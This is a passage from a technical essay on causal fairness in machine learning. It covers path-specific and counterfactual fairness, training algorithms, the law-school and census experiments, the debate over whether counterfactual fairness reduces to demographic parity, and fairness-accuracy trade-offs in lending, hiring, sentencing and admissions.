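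Plečko and Bareinboim analysed 2018 census data on US government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980 (±$1,049) and an indirect effect of $5,126 (±$778) through family status, education and work. The same caution applies here, because any job feature the census did not record would count towards the direct effect.

They also report a spurious effect of −$1,675 (give or take $955), from age, race and nationality. Under their definitions, this effect adds to the gap, and the three parts total $16,781. If it reduces the gap instead, the total is $13,431, which is much closer to $14,000. The sign may well be wrong, because the spurious effect has one sign in their definition and the opposite sign in their summary of estimating formulas. Adding up the parts is an easy check on any analysis of this kind.

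### What counts after a business necessity

Business necessity doesn't change the decomposition, but the parts it justifies are left out of the total that counts as discrimination. In the loan example, that total depends on what a court accepts as a business necessity.

| What the court accepts | Gap that counts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.256 |
| Age | 0.220 |
| Credit file | 0.136 |
| Age and credit file | 0.100 |

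A court that accepts the credit file must also decide whether to excuse the path from age through the credit file to default, which carries 0.016 of the 0.036 spurious disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim assign this path to age, so it still counts in the third row. A sceptic in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense who regarded the credit file as a resolving variable would excuse it, lowering the total to 0.120.

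An accepted path may carry as much disparity in a prediction as it does in the outcome, so only the excess counts. If a Florida court accepted the paths through age and gender but no others, 13.7 of the 17.5 points of disparity in Northpointe's predictions would count, ignoring the small excess in the spurious effect. If the court also accepted the paths through past offences and the current charge, 8.7 points would count. Of these, 6.0 come from the direct path, and 2.7 are the amount by which the indirect effect on the predictions exceeds the indirect effect on reoffending.

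A single total can mislead when the effects along different paths have opposite signs, because they can cancel out. At the accountancy firm, a court that accepted neither age nor the test would find a total of zero, even though it would object to both paths. The court should therefore judge each path separately.

Courts may also want finer distinctions than the standard fairness model allows. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who accepts disparity due to age, prior offences and the current charge, but rejects disparity due to gender and juvenile offences. The analyst must then divide both the spurious and the indirect effect by variable. If a juvenile record also makes later offences more likely, the judge must decide whether to accept the path from race through juvenile offences to prior offences. If he accepts it because it runs through prior offences, but rejects the path that runs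 directly from juvenile offences to reoffending, juvenile offences are a recanting witness, and the analyst cannot separate the two effects using the data. If he instead rejects every path through juvenile offences, the analyst can estimate their combined effect, provided there is no hidden confounding.

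## Counterfactual fairness and how to train for it

Average effects along paths can be zero even if a model raises some people's scores because of their race and lowers others'. Counterfactual fairness instead applies the test to each person. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have had the same distribution had her protected attribute been different:

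P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, all features x and all values a and a′. Ŷ_a is the prediction under do(A = a). Both sides condition on the person's actual features and attribute, because these carry information about her background factors U. On the right-hand side, A then changes to a′, along with everything it affects. The loan applicant's predicted risk fell from 7 to 5 when A changed from 1 to 0, so the bank's score is not counterfactually fair.

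Counterfactual fairness requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same when the protected attribute changes, but it allows individual predictions to change. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, describe a model that predicts success for short people who are charming and for tall people who are not. Half of all people are charming, and the recorded features don't indicate who is. Everyone therefore has a 50% chance of being predicted to succeed at either height, which satisfies the definition, although a change of height would reverse each person's prediction. Kusner and colleagues considered requiring the two predictions to be equal with certainty but preferred the weaker version. The two versions are equivalent for the predictors their method trains.

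### Two people with the same features

Counterfactual fairness can require different predictions for people with the same features. Suppose a test gives members of one group (A = 1) an undeserved extra point, so that the score is X = A + U, where U is ability. The predictor Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair, but it gives different predictions to two people with the same score if only one of them belongs to that group.

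| | A | U | X | Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana, had A been 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ana's prediction is one point lower than Ben's, although they have the same test score. The predictor is still counterfactually fair, because Ana's prediction would have been 9 in either group. The gap comes from a difference in ability, so an analyst who compared people with the same X would be wrong to attribute it to group membership.

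The predictor Ŷ = X, by contrast, treats Ana and Ben alike, but Ana's prediction would have dropped from 10 to 9 if she had belonged to the other group. A developer needs A as an input to compute the fair prediction, because it requires subtracting A from X.

### Why predictors built from non-descendants are fair

A *descendant* of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. The abduction step infers the background factors from the person's actual data, and this inference is the same on both sides of the definition. The action step changes only A. In the prediction step, each non-descendant keeps its value because neither its own equation nor the equations of its causes contain A. The output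 of a predictor that uses only non-descendants therefore stays the same too.

The converse is false. X is a descendant of A in the test example, but X − A is a fair predictor because the two effects of A cancel.

In the loan model, neighbourhood and credit file are both descendants of race, and only the background factors are not. The bank's score is 2A + 2U_P + U_M. Dropping the 2A term gives a counterfactually fair score, which the bank can compute as P + M − 2A. The applicant's score is then 5. Because this formula includes race (A), a lender that may not use race as an input cannot compute the fair score.

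The fair score also understates her actual risk, since her payment trouble is real whatever caused it. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, asks whether lending to such an applicant helps her. He suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and public or charitable money to share the cost of failure. That seems right to me only as a division of labour in which the score is used to decide who deserves a chance and someone else has to pay for the defaults.

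### The training algorithm

Background factors are rarely observed, so the developer has to infer them. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm has five steps.

1. Posit a causal model of how A and the background factors U produce the features, and fit it to the data.
2. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that the model implies for someone with her features and attribute.
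3. Copy her record once per draw and add the drawn value to each copy.
4. Train a predictor of Y on the enlarged data, using only U and the features that A does not affect.
5. For a new applicant, draw values of U in the same way and report the average prediction.

In the earlier university scenario, discrimination distorted both the students' records, X = αA + βU, and their later success, Y = γU + ηA. The algorithm recovers U as (X − αA)/β. If U is independent of A, regressing Y on U gives γU plus a constant, which removes both distortions.

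A mistake in the first step carries through to the predictions. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. An analyst who draws the last arrow backwards will think that race does not affect the choice of car and will use the car as an input, so race will influence the predictions through it.

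Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the information in the features.

| Level | Inputs to the predictor | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed non-descendants of A | Which variables A does not affect |
| 2 | Latent variables inferred from the features | How the latent variables and A produce the features, with some randomness |
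| 3 | Error terms computed from the features | An exact equation for each feature, such as a part explained by A plus an error |

Level 1 is the safest but seldom practical, because race and sex affect most of what lenders and universities record.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on the survey of 21,790 law students described earlier. They believed that race and sex influenced entrance-exam scores, earlier grades and first-year grades, which left no inputs for Level 1. For Level 2, they used the latent "knowledge" variable from their causal model, which they assumed was independent of race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then used the prediction errors as inputs.

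| Model | Typical error for first-year grades |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Level 3, error terms | 0.918 |
| Level 2, knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5 and 6 percent larger than the full model's. Part of this increase is intended, since the recorded grades may reflect discrimination that a fair model should not reproduce.

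Their test of fairness was less informative because they simulated the students from the fitted knowledge model, which assumes that the model is true. They defend this as the usual way to assess causal methods. The test shows how the other models behave if that assumption holds, but it cannot show that the knowledge they inferred is independent of race among real students.

Rosenblatt and Witter checked that independence in a later rerun. The distribution of inferred knowledge did not differ detectably between groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95). The distributions of the Level 3 error terms did differ, with very strong evidence for the exam score (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). The additive equations used in the more accurate of the two fair models were therefore wrong for these data.

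### Learning the missing parts from data

Newer methods are designed to work without a causal model from the analyst. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. For each one, they generated a dataset in which the protected attribute A had its usual effects, then removed the arrows leading out of A and generated the labels again. The network learned to predict the second set of labels from the first dataset. An analyst using it has to specify which column is the protected attribute but does not have to supply a graph.

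On 40 percent of 600 synthetic datasets, no competing method beat the network on both fairness and accuracy, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On the law-school data, changing race altered no student's predicted probability by more than 0.05. On census income data, the largest change was below 0.2. The law-school and census results again depend on causal graphs that the researchers assumed.

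The network handles only one protected attribute with two values, and it behaves like an ordinary classifier if other variables in the data affect that attribute. Removing the effect of race from the law-school predictions also made them correlate more strongly with sex. The method still relies on causal assumptions, which are built into the invented models. If two models produce the same data but different counterfactuals, the network can only favour whichever kind was more common in its training.

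Other methods generate a counterfactual version of each record. Ma and colleagues train a predictor to give similar predictions for the real and generated versions. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two alternatives, averaging the model's internal representations of the versions or averaging its predictions, weighted by the size of each group. In the test example, Ana's two versions have scores of 10 and 9. The average is the same whichever version is real, because the pair is the same. The paper also extends counterfactual fairness to models that output a set of plausible labels instead of a single one.

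This approach differs from the averaging that Lindholm and colleagues proposed for insurance, which changes A but not the features. This approach works only if the generated features are right. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) generates them with a language model instructed to change only features with a plausible causal link to the attribute and to avoid stereotypes. The fairness score is the distance between the predictions for the real and generated records. A score of zero therefore means that the predictions are fair under the language model's assumptions about what race or sex affects, and nobody can observe whether those assumptions are correct.

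In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) learn a latent variable that affects both the protected attribute A and the label, and use it in the predictions. They report fairer results than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. The definition of counterfactual fairness permits this input because a cause of A is not a descendant of A. But by the same reasoning, a lender could use the race of an applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues answer that the mother's race should then count as protected too, and their argument seems to apply to a latent cause of race as well.

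*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting an existing model's predictions without retraining it. The method compares students of similar latent ability. A student at the 70th percentile of her own group's predictions receives the average of every group's 70th-percentile prediction, weighted by group size. The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

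They tested the method on Black and White students in the law-school data, estimating ability with either Kusner and colleagues' causal model or an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few latent variables. All figures are relative to the uncorrected model, which scores 1.

| Source of ability | Method | Error | Unfairness at equal ability | Violation of demographic parity |
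|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Enforcing demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | New method | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.400 | 0.687 |
| Autoencoder | Enforcing demographic parity | 1.024 | 16.600 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | New method | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

With the causal model, the new method removes about 99 percent of the unfairness and increases error by 5 percent. With the autoencoder, fairness seems to add almost no error, but a predictor that uses ability alone still has 69 percent of the original violation of demographic parity. The autoencoder's "ability" must therefore contain a lot of information about race, although the method assumes the two are independent. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias can persist when this happens.

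### Does it reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. If so, a developer could skip the causal model and equalise predictions across groups. In the law-school rerun, two simple methods that do this had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model.

One half of the argument is that counterfactual fairness implies parity. For a predictor Ŷ = g(U), with U independent of A, the proof takes one line:

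P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(g(U) = y | A = a) = P(g(U) = y).

The result is the same for every group, but the proof fails if the predictor uses a confounder. In the earlier default example, 30 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 were under 30. A score that adds 10 points of risk for being under 30 is counterfactually fair because race does not affect age, but it averages 2 points higher in group 1.

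Kusner and colleagues' lemma also requires that A and X determine the background factors exactly. Suppose ability has the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1, but the features reveal it exactly in group 0 and with an error of variance 1 in group 1. The best estimates for group 1 are therefore closer to the average. If a school admits everyone with an estimate above 1, it takes 16 percent of group 0 and 8 percent of group 1. Ability itself would be a fair predictor, but the estimate is not, because a student in group 1 could get a different estimate if her features were as informative as group 0's.

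The other half of the argument, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, call its output U, and define a new predictor that returns U. Changing A does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They accept that this may not hold in a causal model someone else has specified, since their claim concerns a model they can choose.

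Silva replies that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a feature X that is normally distributed in each group, with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The predictor is a person's standing within her own group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

The predictor satisfies parity exactly. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the values of X that a person would have under A = 0 and A = 1. For example, someone two standard deviations above her group's mean receives a prediction of 2.

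| ρ | Her prediction had A been different |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 on average |
| 0 | 0 on average |
| −1 | −2 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. As with the loan equations, even a randomised experiment could not determine ρ. An analyst who writes X = A + U assumes that ρ = 1, perhaps without noticing. This assumption decides the second half of the dispute, and Silva is right that parity cannot replace it.

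In Generali Lince and colleagues' model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same latent ability. They illustrate how this differs from overall parity with synthetic data in which ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A fair comparison must then match high feature values in one group with low values in the other, but overall parity matches high values with high values. Enforcing overall parity left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness.

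The statistical criterion that corresponds to counterfactual fairness can also depend on how the data arose. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies three cases. In the first, A affects how the label is recorded, as when police record more of one group's crimes. In the other two, who enters the data depends on both A and either the label or the features. This selection conditions on a collider, so even features that A does not affect can become associated with A.

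The theory was tested on census data with an invented protected attribute. The table shows how far a counterfactually fair predictor departed from each criterion. *Calibration* means that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of labels in every group.

| How A and the label became associated | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recording | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
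| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the features | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each case the predictor satisfied the criterion that the theory identifies and violated the other two. The equivalence requires that nothing in the model causes A and that, once A is known, only features unaffected by A help to predict the label. The red-car example violates the second condition. The equivalence also requires faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. Silva's predictor achieves parity through such a cancellation, so his counterexample does not contradict the theorem.

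Failing demographic parity can still show that decisions are counterfactually unfair, though satisfying it does not show that they are fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if nothing confounds sex with department or admission, counterfactually fair admissions at Berkeley would have satisfied demographic parity. The actual admissions did not, so under that assumption they were counterfactually unfair, even though women's admission rates matched or exceeded men's in most of the six majors. Anyone who considers department choice a legitimate influence on admission will therefore want a version of counterfactual fairness that applies only to some causal paths.

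## Predictors that block only the illegitimate paths, and what they cost

Someone who accepts department choice as a legitimate influence on admission can use *path-specific counterfactual fairness*. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it for a chosen set of unfair paths:

P(Ŷ_a,w = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′,w = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y, x, a and a′, where w is the person's actual values of the features that lie on no unfair path. If only the direct path from gender to admission is unfair, w is the department. A woman who applied to department C must then have the same chance as she would have had as a man applying to C. A variable that lies on both a fair and an unfair path is not part of w, so the definition removes its influence along both.

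### Subtracting the influence of a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues work out a procedure for the benevolent observer, who objects only to paths that run through a proxy. Suppose a lender predicts risk from neighbourhood disadvantage, P, which the observer has labelled a proxy, and payment trouble, X:

P = α_P A + U_P

X = α_X A + βP + U_X

Ŷ = λ_P P + λ_X X.

The lender has to choose the weights λ_P and λ_X so that an intervention on neighbourhood leaves the prediction unchanged.

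1. Set P to p, which cuts its link to race.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the prediction, which gives Ŷ = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + U_X).
3. Require that p make no difference, so λ_P = −λ_X β.
4. Fit the one remaining weight, λ, to the training data.

The result is Ŷ = λ(X − βP), which uses the credit file but subtracts the part that neighbourhood produced. Leaving neighbourhood out of the inputs would not remove its influence, because λX still contains λβP. The lender needs the proxy as an input to cancel that influence, unless the proxy affects no other feature. Race still affects the prediction through α_X A, which the benevolent observer allows.

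The difficulty is estimating β. Regressing X on P and keeping the residual gives the wrong adjustment, because race confounds neighbourhood and credit file. Suppose that all the coefficients are 1 and that A, U_P and U_X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct adjusted feature is then X − P. But A and U_P contribute equally to P, so the best estimate of A given P is P/2. The regression therefore estimates X as P + P/2 = 1.5P, which leaves a residual of X − 1.5P.

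Subtracting 1.5P removes too much. If an applicant moved to a neighbourhood with P one unit higher, her X would rise by 1 but the adjusted feature would fall by 0.5, so moving to a worse neighbourhood would lower her predicted risk. The same move would leave X − P unchanged, as it should. But X − P is correlated with neighbourhood, because race affects both, while X − 1.5P is not. An auditor who checked only for correlation with the proxy would therefore reject the predictor that uses X − P and accept the one that uses X − 1.5P.

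A lender with records of race can regress the feature X on both the proxy P and race A, which gives the correct coefficient of 1. She needs race only for training, since the finished formula does not contain it. Without these records, estimating the coefficient is much harder. Kilbertus and colleagues mention instrumental variables, which affect the proxy but have no other connection to the feature.

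### Why the sceptic needs the attribute as an input

The sceptic objects to every path that no resolving variable excuses. Suppose an employer uses an exam result, M, which the sceptic accepts as resolving, and an interview score, X:

M = α_M A + U_M

X = α_X A + βM + U_X.

The remaining unfair path is A → X → Ŷ, which might reflect prejudiced interviewers. To isolate it, Kilbertus and colleagues replace each exam result with a random draw, m, from the overall distribution of results. The predictor λ_M M + λ_X X then becomes

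(λ_M + λ_X β)m + λ_X α_X A + λ_X U_X.

The employer has to remove the term λ_X α_X A. Changing the weight on the exam cannot remove it, because m no longer depends on A. If A is not an input, she must set λ_X to zero and discard the interview. She then also loses U_X, which does not depend on A and may measure real ability. If A is an input, she can replace X with X − α_X A and keep U_X.

One exception is when two interviewers distort their scores by the same amount, because the difference between the scores then does not depend on A. But Kilbertus and colleagues know of no systematic way to find such combinations of features, and the difference may be useless for prediction. In general, an employer who may not use gender has to discard the feature, even if she wants to use gender only to undo someone else's prejudice.

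### Methods that start from a causal graph

Both procedures assume linear equations. Other methods are more flexible, but they ask for just as much causal knowledge.

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser fit the model by maximum likelihood, subject to a limit on the path-specific effect along the unfair paths. The analyst must supply the causal graph. The effect must also be identifiable, so the method cannot handle a recanting witness without further assumptions. The limit applies only to the average effect, so the effect for an individual can exceed it.

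Silvia Chiappa's method instead corrects the features when the model makes a prediction, according to Ashurst and colleagues' comparison of the two methods. It infers an applicant's background factors, then recomputes the features as if A had taken a baseline value along the unfair paths only. The adjusted interview score X − α_X A is a simple linear case. The correction can preserve more information than dropping a feature, but it requires each applicant's A and a model of how every affected feature arises.

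The software package *fairadapt* changes the data before training. It uses optimal transport, which for a single numerical feature, such as prior offences, gives each person the value at the same rank in the baseline group. The analyst supplies the graph and chooses which variables to leave unchanged. She must also assume that each person would have had the same rank in the baseline group, which is the untestable assumption ρ = 1 from Silva's counterexample.

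*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* applies fairadapt to the Florida reoffending data, for a hypothetical court that accepts disparity only from age and gender. The figures are percentage points added to the gap between non-White and White people, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the new predictions.

| Path | Northpointe's predictions | Predictions from adapted data |
|---|---|---|
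| Direct | 6.0 | −0.7 (−1.8 to 0.4) |
| Indirect | 7.7 | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Spurious (accepted) | 3.8 | 2.8 (1.5 to 4.0) |

Adapting the data removed most of the two forbidden effects and kept the accepted effect close to 3.2 points, its size in recorded reoffending. The results still don't rule out an indirect effect of about 2 points.

FairPFN, the network trained on simulated causal models, learned to block every path out of the protected attribute. To leave some paths open, its designers would have to train it on simulations that kept the arrows along those paths, and an analyst would have to specify which real variables lie on them.

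### Methods that need only a list of admissible variables

Few analysts can draw a full causal graph with confidence. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, ask only for a list of *admissible* variables, through which the attribute may influence the prediction. These are resolving variables under another name. A predictor is *justifiably fair* if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 0, K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 1, K = k))

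for every prediction y, every set of variables K that includes all the admissible ones, and all values k.

The definition fixes other variables because discrimination can cancel out on average. For example, one department might admit only qualified men and another only qualified women. If half the applicants are qualified and half apply to each department, a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women get in. Changing an applicant's gender then has no effect on average, but it does affect admission once an intervention fixes the department. Salimi and colleagues use this example to criticize the proxy test of Kilbertus and colleagues, which compares overall distributions and would not detect the discrimination if gender itself counted as the proxy.

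An analyst can meet the definition without knowing the causal graph. If the label in the training data is independent of the attribute and all inadmissible variables, given the admissible ones, then any model that predicts this label accurately is justifiably fair. Salimi and colleagues therefore add and delete as few rows as they can to make the independence hold. Suppose that, among people with the same job, hours and education, 40 of 100 married people and 20 of 100 unmarried people have high incomes. If the rows are adjusted until both rates are equal, marital status no longer helps predict income among them.

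They tested this on census records of about 48,000 people. They treated marital status as inadmissible because the income column gives household income for married people, and more of the men in the data were married. They measured discrimination by how much gender changed the odds of a high-income prediction among people with the same admissible characteristics. The most flexible version of the method removed almost half of this discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1 percent. The remaining discrimination usually favoured women, whereas the original data had favoured men.

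The repair removes the predictive value of every variable that is not on the short list of admissible variables, including any that the attribute does not affect. It also allows any effect of the attribute that passes through an admissible variable, whatever happened earlier on the path.

*Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first problem by testing each feature. The method keeps a feature if it is independent of the protected attribute given some of the admissible variables. It also keeps a feature that carries information about the attribute if the feature adds no further information about the label, since the best predictor would ignore it. Because thousands of separate tests would produce many errors by chance, a faster version tests features in groups and splits a group only when the group fails the test.

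In experiments on data about medical care, credit, reoffending and income, a model that used every feature was the most accurate and the least fair. A model that used only the admissible variables was fair but considerably less accurate. A model that used the selected features was very fair and lost little accuracy.

The tests rely on faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not cancel exactly. Suppose X₁ is the result of a coin toss, and X₂ equals X₁ in one group and its opposite in the other. Each feature alone is unrelated to group membership and passes the test, but together they identify the group perfectly. Real features are unlikely to combine so exactly, but a model with thousands of inputs might contain weaker combinations of this kind. It would therefore be sensible to check whether the selected features jointly predict the attribute.

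### Equal averages and displaced effects

A predictor can look fair because one path's effect offsets another's, or because an unfair effect has moved to a permitted path. Suppose a company predicts salary, Y, in thousands of dollars, from gender and grade, M. Half the employees are men (A = 1), and

M = 2A + U_M

Y = A + M + U_Y,

where U_M has variance 1. Men are two grades higher on average and earn $1,000 more than women in the same grade, so the total gap is $3,000. The table compares linear predictors, omitting a constant from each formula. The last column gives the increase in mean squared error over the unconstrained predictor.

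| Predictor | Formula | Direct effect | Effect through grade | Gap | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | A + M | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Gender left out | 1.25M | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Direct path blocked, grade path unchanged | M | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Equal averages | M − 2A | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Both paths blocked | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |

M − 2A is the most accurate linear predictor that gives men and women the same average. It cancels men's advantage in grades by predicting $2,000 more for a woman than for a man in the same grade, so both paths stay open. The *fair prediction theorem* in Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* shows that this outcome is normal. If the coefficients in a linear version of the standard fairness model are drawn at random, then with probability 1 the most accurate linear predictor with no gap between the groups has a nonzero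 effect along at least one of the direct, indirect and spurious paths.

Whether the cancellation is objectionable depends on why men have higher grades. M − 2A equals U_M, so it is counterfactually fair and ranks people by how senior they are relative to others of their gender. That could be a reasonable correction if the company promoted men unfairly, but it penalises men for their gender if the grades are deserved. A developer who looks only at the averages will not notice that using this formula means taking a position on whether the grades are deserved.

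Ashurst and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid an unfair path may push the effect onto a permitted one, and the row with gender left out shows this. The direct effect disappears, but the weight on grade rises from 1 to 1.25 because grade is now the model's only source of information about gender. The same shift penalised statistics degrees in the hiring example. Measuring the path-specific introduced effect would reveal it, since gender's effect through grade is 2.5 in the predictions and only 2 in the label.

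In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) define a fair predictor in a way that rules out this shift. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along the forbidden paths, and along each permitted path it must have the same effect on the prediction as on the label. In the salary example, this gives the third row of the table.

### What each path costs in accuracy

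Plečko and Bareinboim use the same definition to calculate each path's *path-specific excess loss*, the increase in prediction error when the predictor has to block one more path. In the salary example, blocking the direct path first increases the error by 0.25, and then blocking the path through grade adds another 3. In the opposite order, blocking the grade path adds 2 and blocking the direct path adds 1.25. Averaging the two orders gives 0.75 for the direct path and 2.5 for the grade path.

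They also divide the reduction in the gap by the loss of accuracy. Blocking the direct path narrows the gap by 1 and reduces accuracy by 0.75, a ratio of about 1.3. Blocking the grade path narrows the gap by 2 and reduces accuracy by 2.5, a ratio of 0.8. A company that wanted to narrow the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible would start with the direct path.

For general coefficients, with M = βA + U_M and Y = αA + γM + U_Y, and σ² the variance of U_M, the costs in the first order are

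- Direct path: α²/4
- Path through the mediator: (γ²β² + 2αγβ)/4 + γ²σ²

The printed formulas differ because their predictors omit the constant, which doubles every term except γ²σ². They also give the αγβ term half its correct size. The γ²σ² term accounts for much of the prediction error added by blocking the mediator. It represents differences in grade among people of the same gender, which a linear predictor must discard because any weight on grade would reopen the path.

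In practice, the researchers train a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the squared violations of the fairness conditions. If λ is too small, the network violates the conditions on new data, and if it is too large, the network loses more accuracy than necessary. They search for the smallest λ at which statistical tests on separate data detect no violation. With little test data, the tests are weak, so this procedure could accept an unfair predictor.

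They applied the method to the 2018 census data on government employees to predict the logarithm of salary. None of the constraints improved accuracy. Blocking the indirect path through family status, education and work reduced accuracy more than blocking the direct or spurious paths. Removing the direct effect of gender reduced disparity the most per unit of added error. From this and similar analyses of reoffending and credit data, they conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

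Other researchers have found that enforcing fairness reduces accuracy little or not at all. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the fairness criteria they enforce. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so enforcing that criterion may reduce accuracy only a little when the label is easy to predict. The best possible predictor is already calibrated. But blocking forbidden paths requires changing even a perfect predictor if the attribute affects the label along one of them, because the predictor reproduces that effect.

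Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded label, so calling lost accuracy a "cost" is misleading when the label is biased. Suppose the extra $1,000 for men in the salary example is due entirely to prejudice, and a fair salary would depend only on grade. Measured against fair salaries with the same overall average, the predictor that blocks the direct path has no avoidable error, while the unconstrained predictor has an extra error of 0.25. An employer who defends a criterion as a business necessity because dropping it would reduce accuracy should therefore have to show that the label measures the right thing.

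### From demographic parity to predictive parity

*Predictive parity* is another name for calibration, under which a given prediction corresponds to the same risk in every group. The best predictor that has the attribute A as an input satisfies it, because its prediction accounts for everything A reveals about the label. If A and the label are associated, a predictor cannot in general satisfy both predictive parity and demographic parity.

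*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* presents demographic parity and predictive parity as opposite ends of a range. If a court permits no paths, every effect of A on the prediction must be zero, which leads to demographic parity. If it permits every path and requires A to have the same effects on the prediction as on the label, the result is close to predictive parity. If it permits only some paths, the requirement falls between the two.

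The paper tests this by making four adapted versions of the Florida data and training a model on each. One version permitted no disparity from the confounders (age and gender) or the mediators (juvenile offences, prior offences and the current charge). The others permitted disparity from the confounders only, the mediators only, or both. All four blocked the direct path from race to recorded reoffending, though race had almost no direct effect on it.

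The version that permitted neither set produced the smallest gap in predictions and the largest violation of predictive parity. The version that permitted both produced the largest gap and the smallest violation, and its predictions were more accurate. The criminal record accounted for most of the difference between these versions, while age and gender had little effect.

These results leave the conflict in place, since a court that accepts prior offences still gives up demographic parity. But they make the choice more concrete, and people may find it easier to argue about whether prior offences should count than about which statistical criterion is correct. However, predictive parity uses recorded reoffending as its standard, so a court that moves towards it also accepts any bias that policing has introduced into those records.

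### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

Fairness constraints can also reduce welfare, sometimes for the people they are meant to help. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college with a limited number of places. It chooses a probability of admission for each combination of observed features x. Its officials value admitting an applicant at

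u(x) = P(she would graduate if admitted | x) + λ × 1[A = 1],

where A = 1 marks an under-represented group, the last factor is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight an official gives to diversity. The officials may disagree about λ. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another one, within the same number of places, that every official prefers.

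For example, a college might use a lottery to fill 500 places from two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Applicants with high scores graduate 90 percent of the time and those with low scores 30 percent. In the under-represented group, 400 applicants have high scores, compared with 600 in the other group. The lottery would admit about 250 people from each group, and 300 of the 500 would graduate. If the college instead admitted 260 high scorers from the under-represented group and 240 from the other, it would have more diversity and 450 graduates, so every official would prefer this policy.

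Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causally fair policies have this defect for almost every distribution of applicants, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero. The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, and two criteria that equalise admission rates among applicants with the same prospects, such as those who would graduate if admitted. The proof assumes that officials agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that the value of applicants varies continuously, without large numbers of exact ties.

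The reason is easiest to see for the criteria based on prospects. A policy that is not dominated must admit the best applicants in each group, down to some threshold for that group, so a college with two groups of applicants and a fixed number of places can choose only how to divide the places between the groups. Fairness requires equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not, and a single division of the places can meet both conditions only by luck.

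A simulation of 100,000 applicants illustrates the theorem. In it, race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores, and the admissions committee sees only race and the score. For an official with λ = ¼, the best policy under each fairness criterion admitted fewer people from the under-represented group and produced fewer graduates than some other policy would have.

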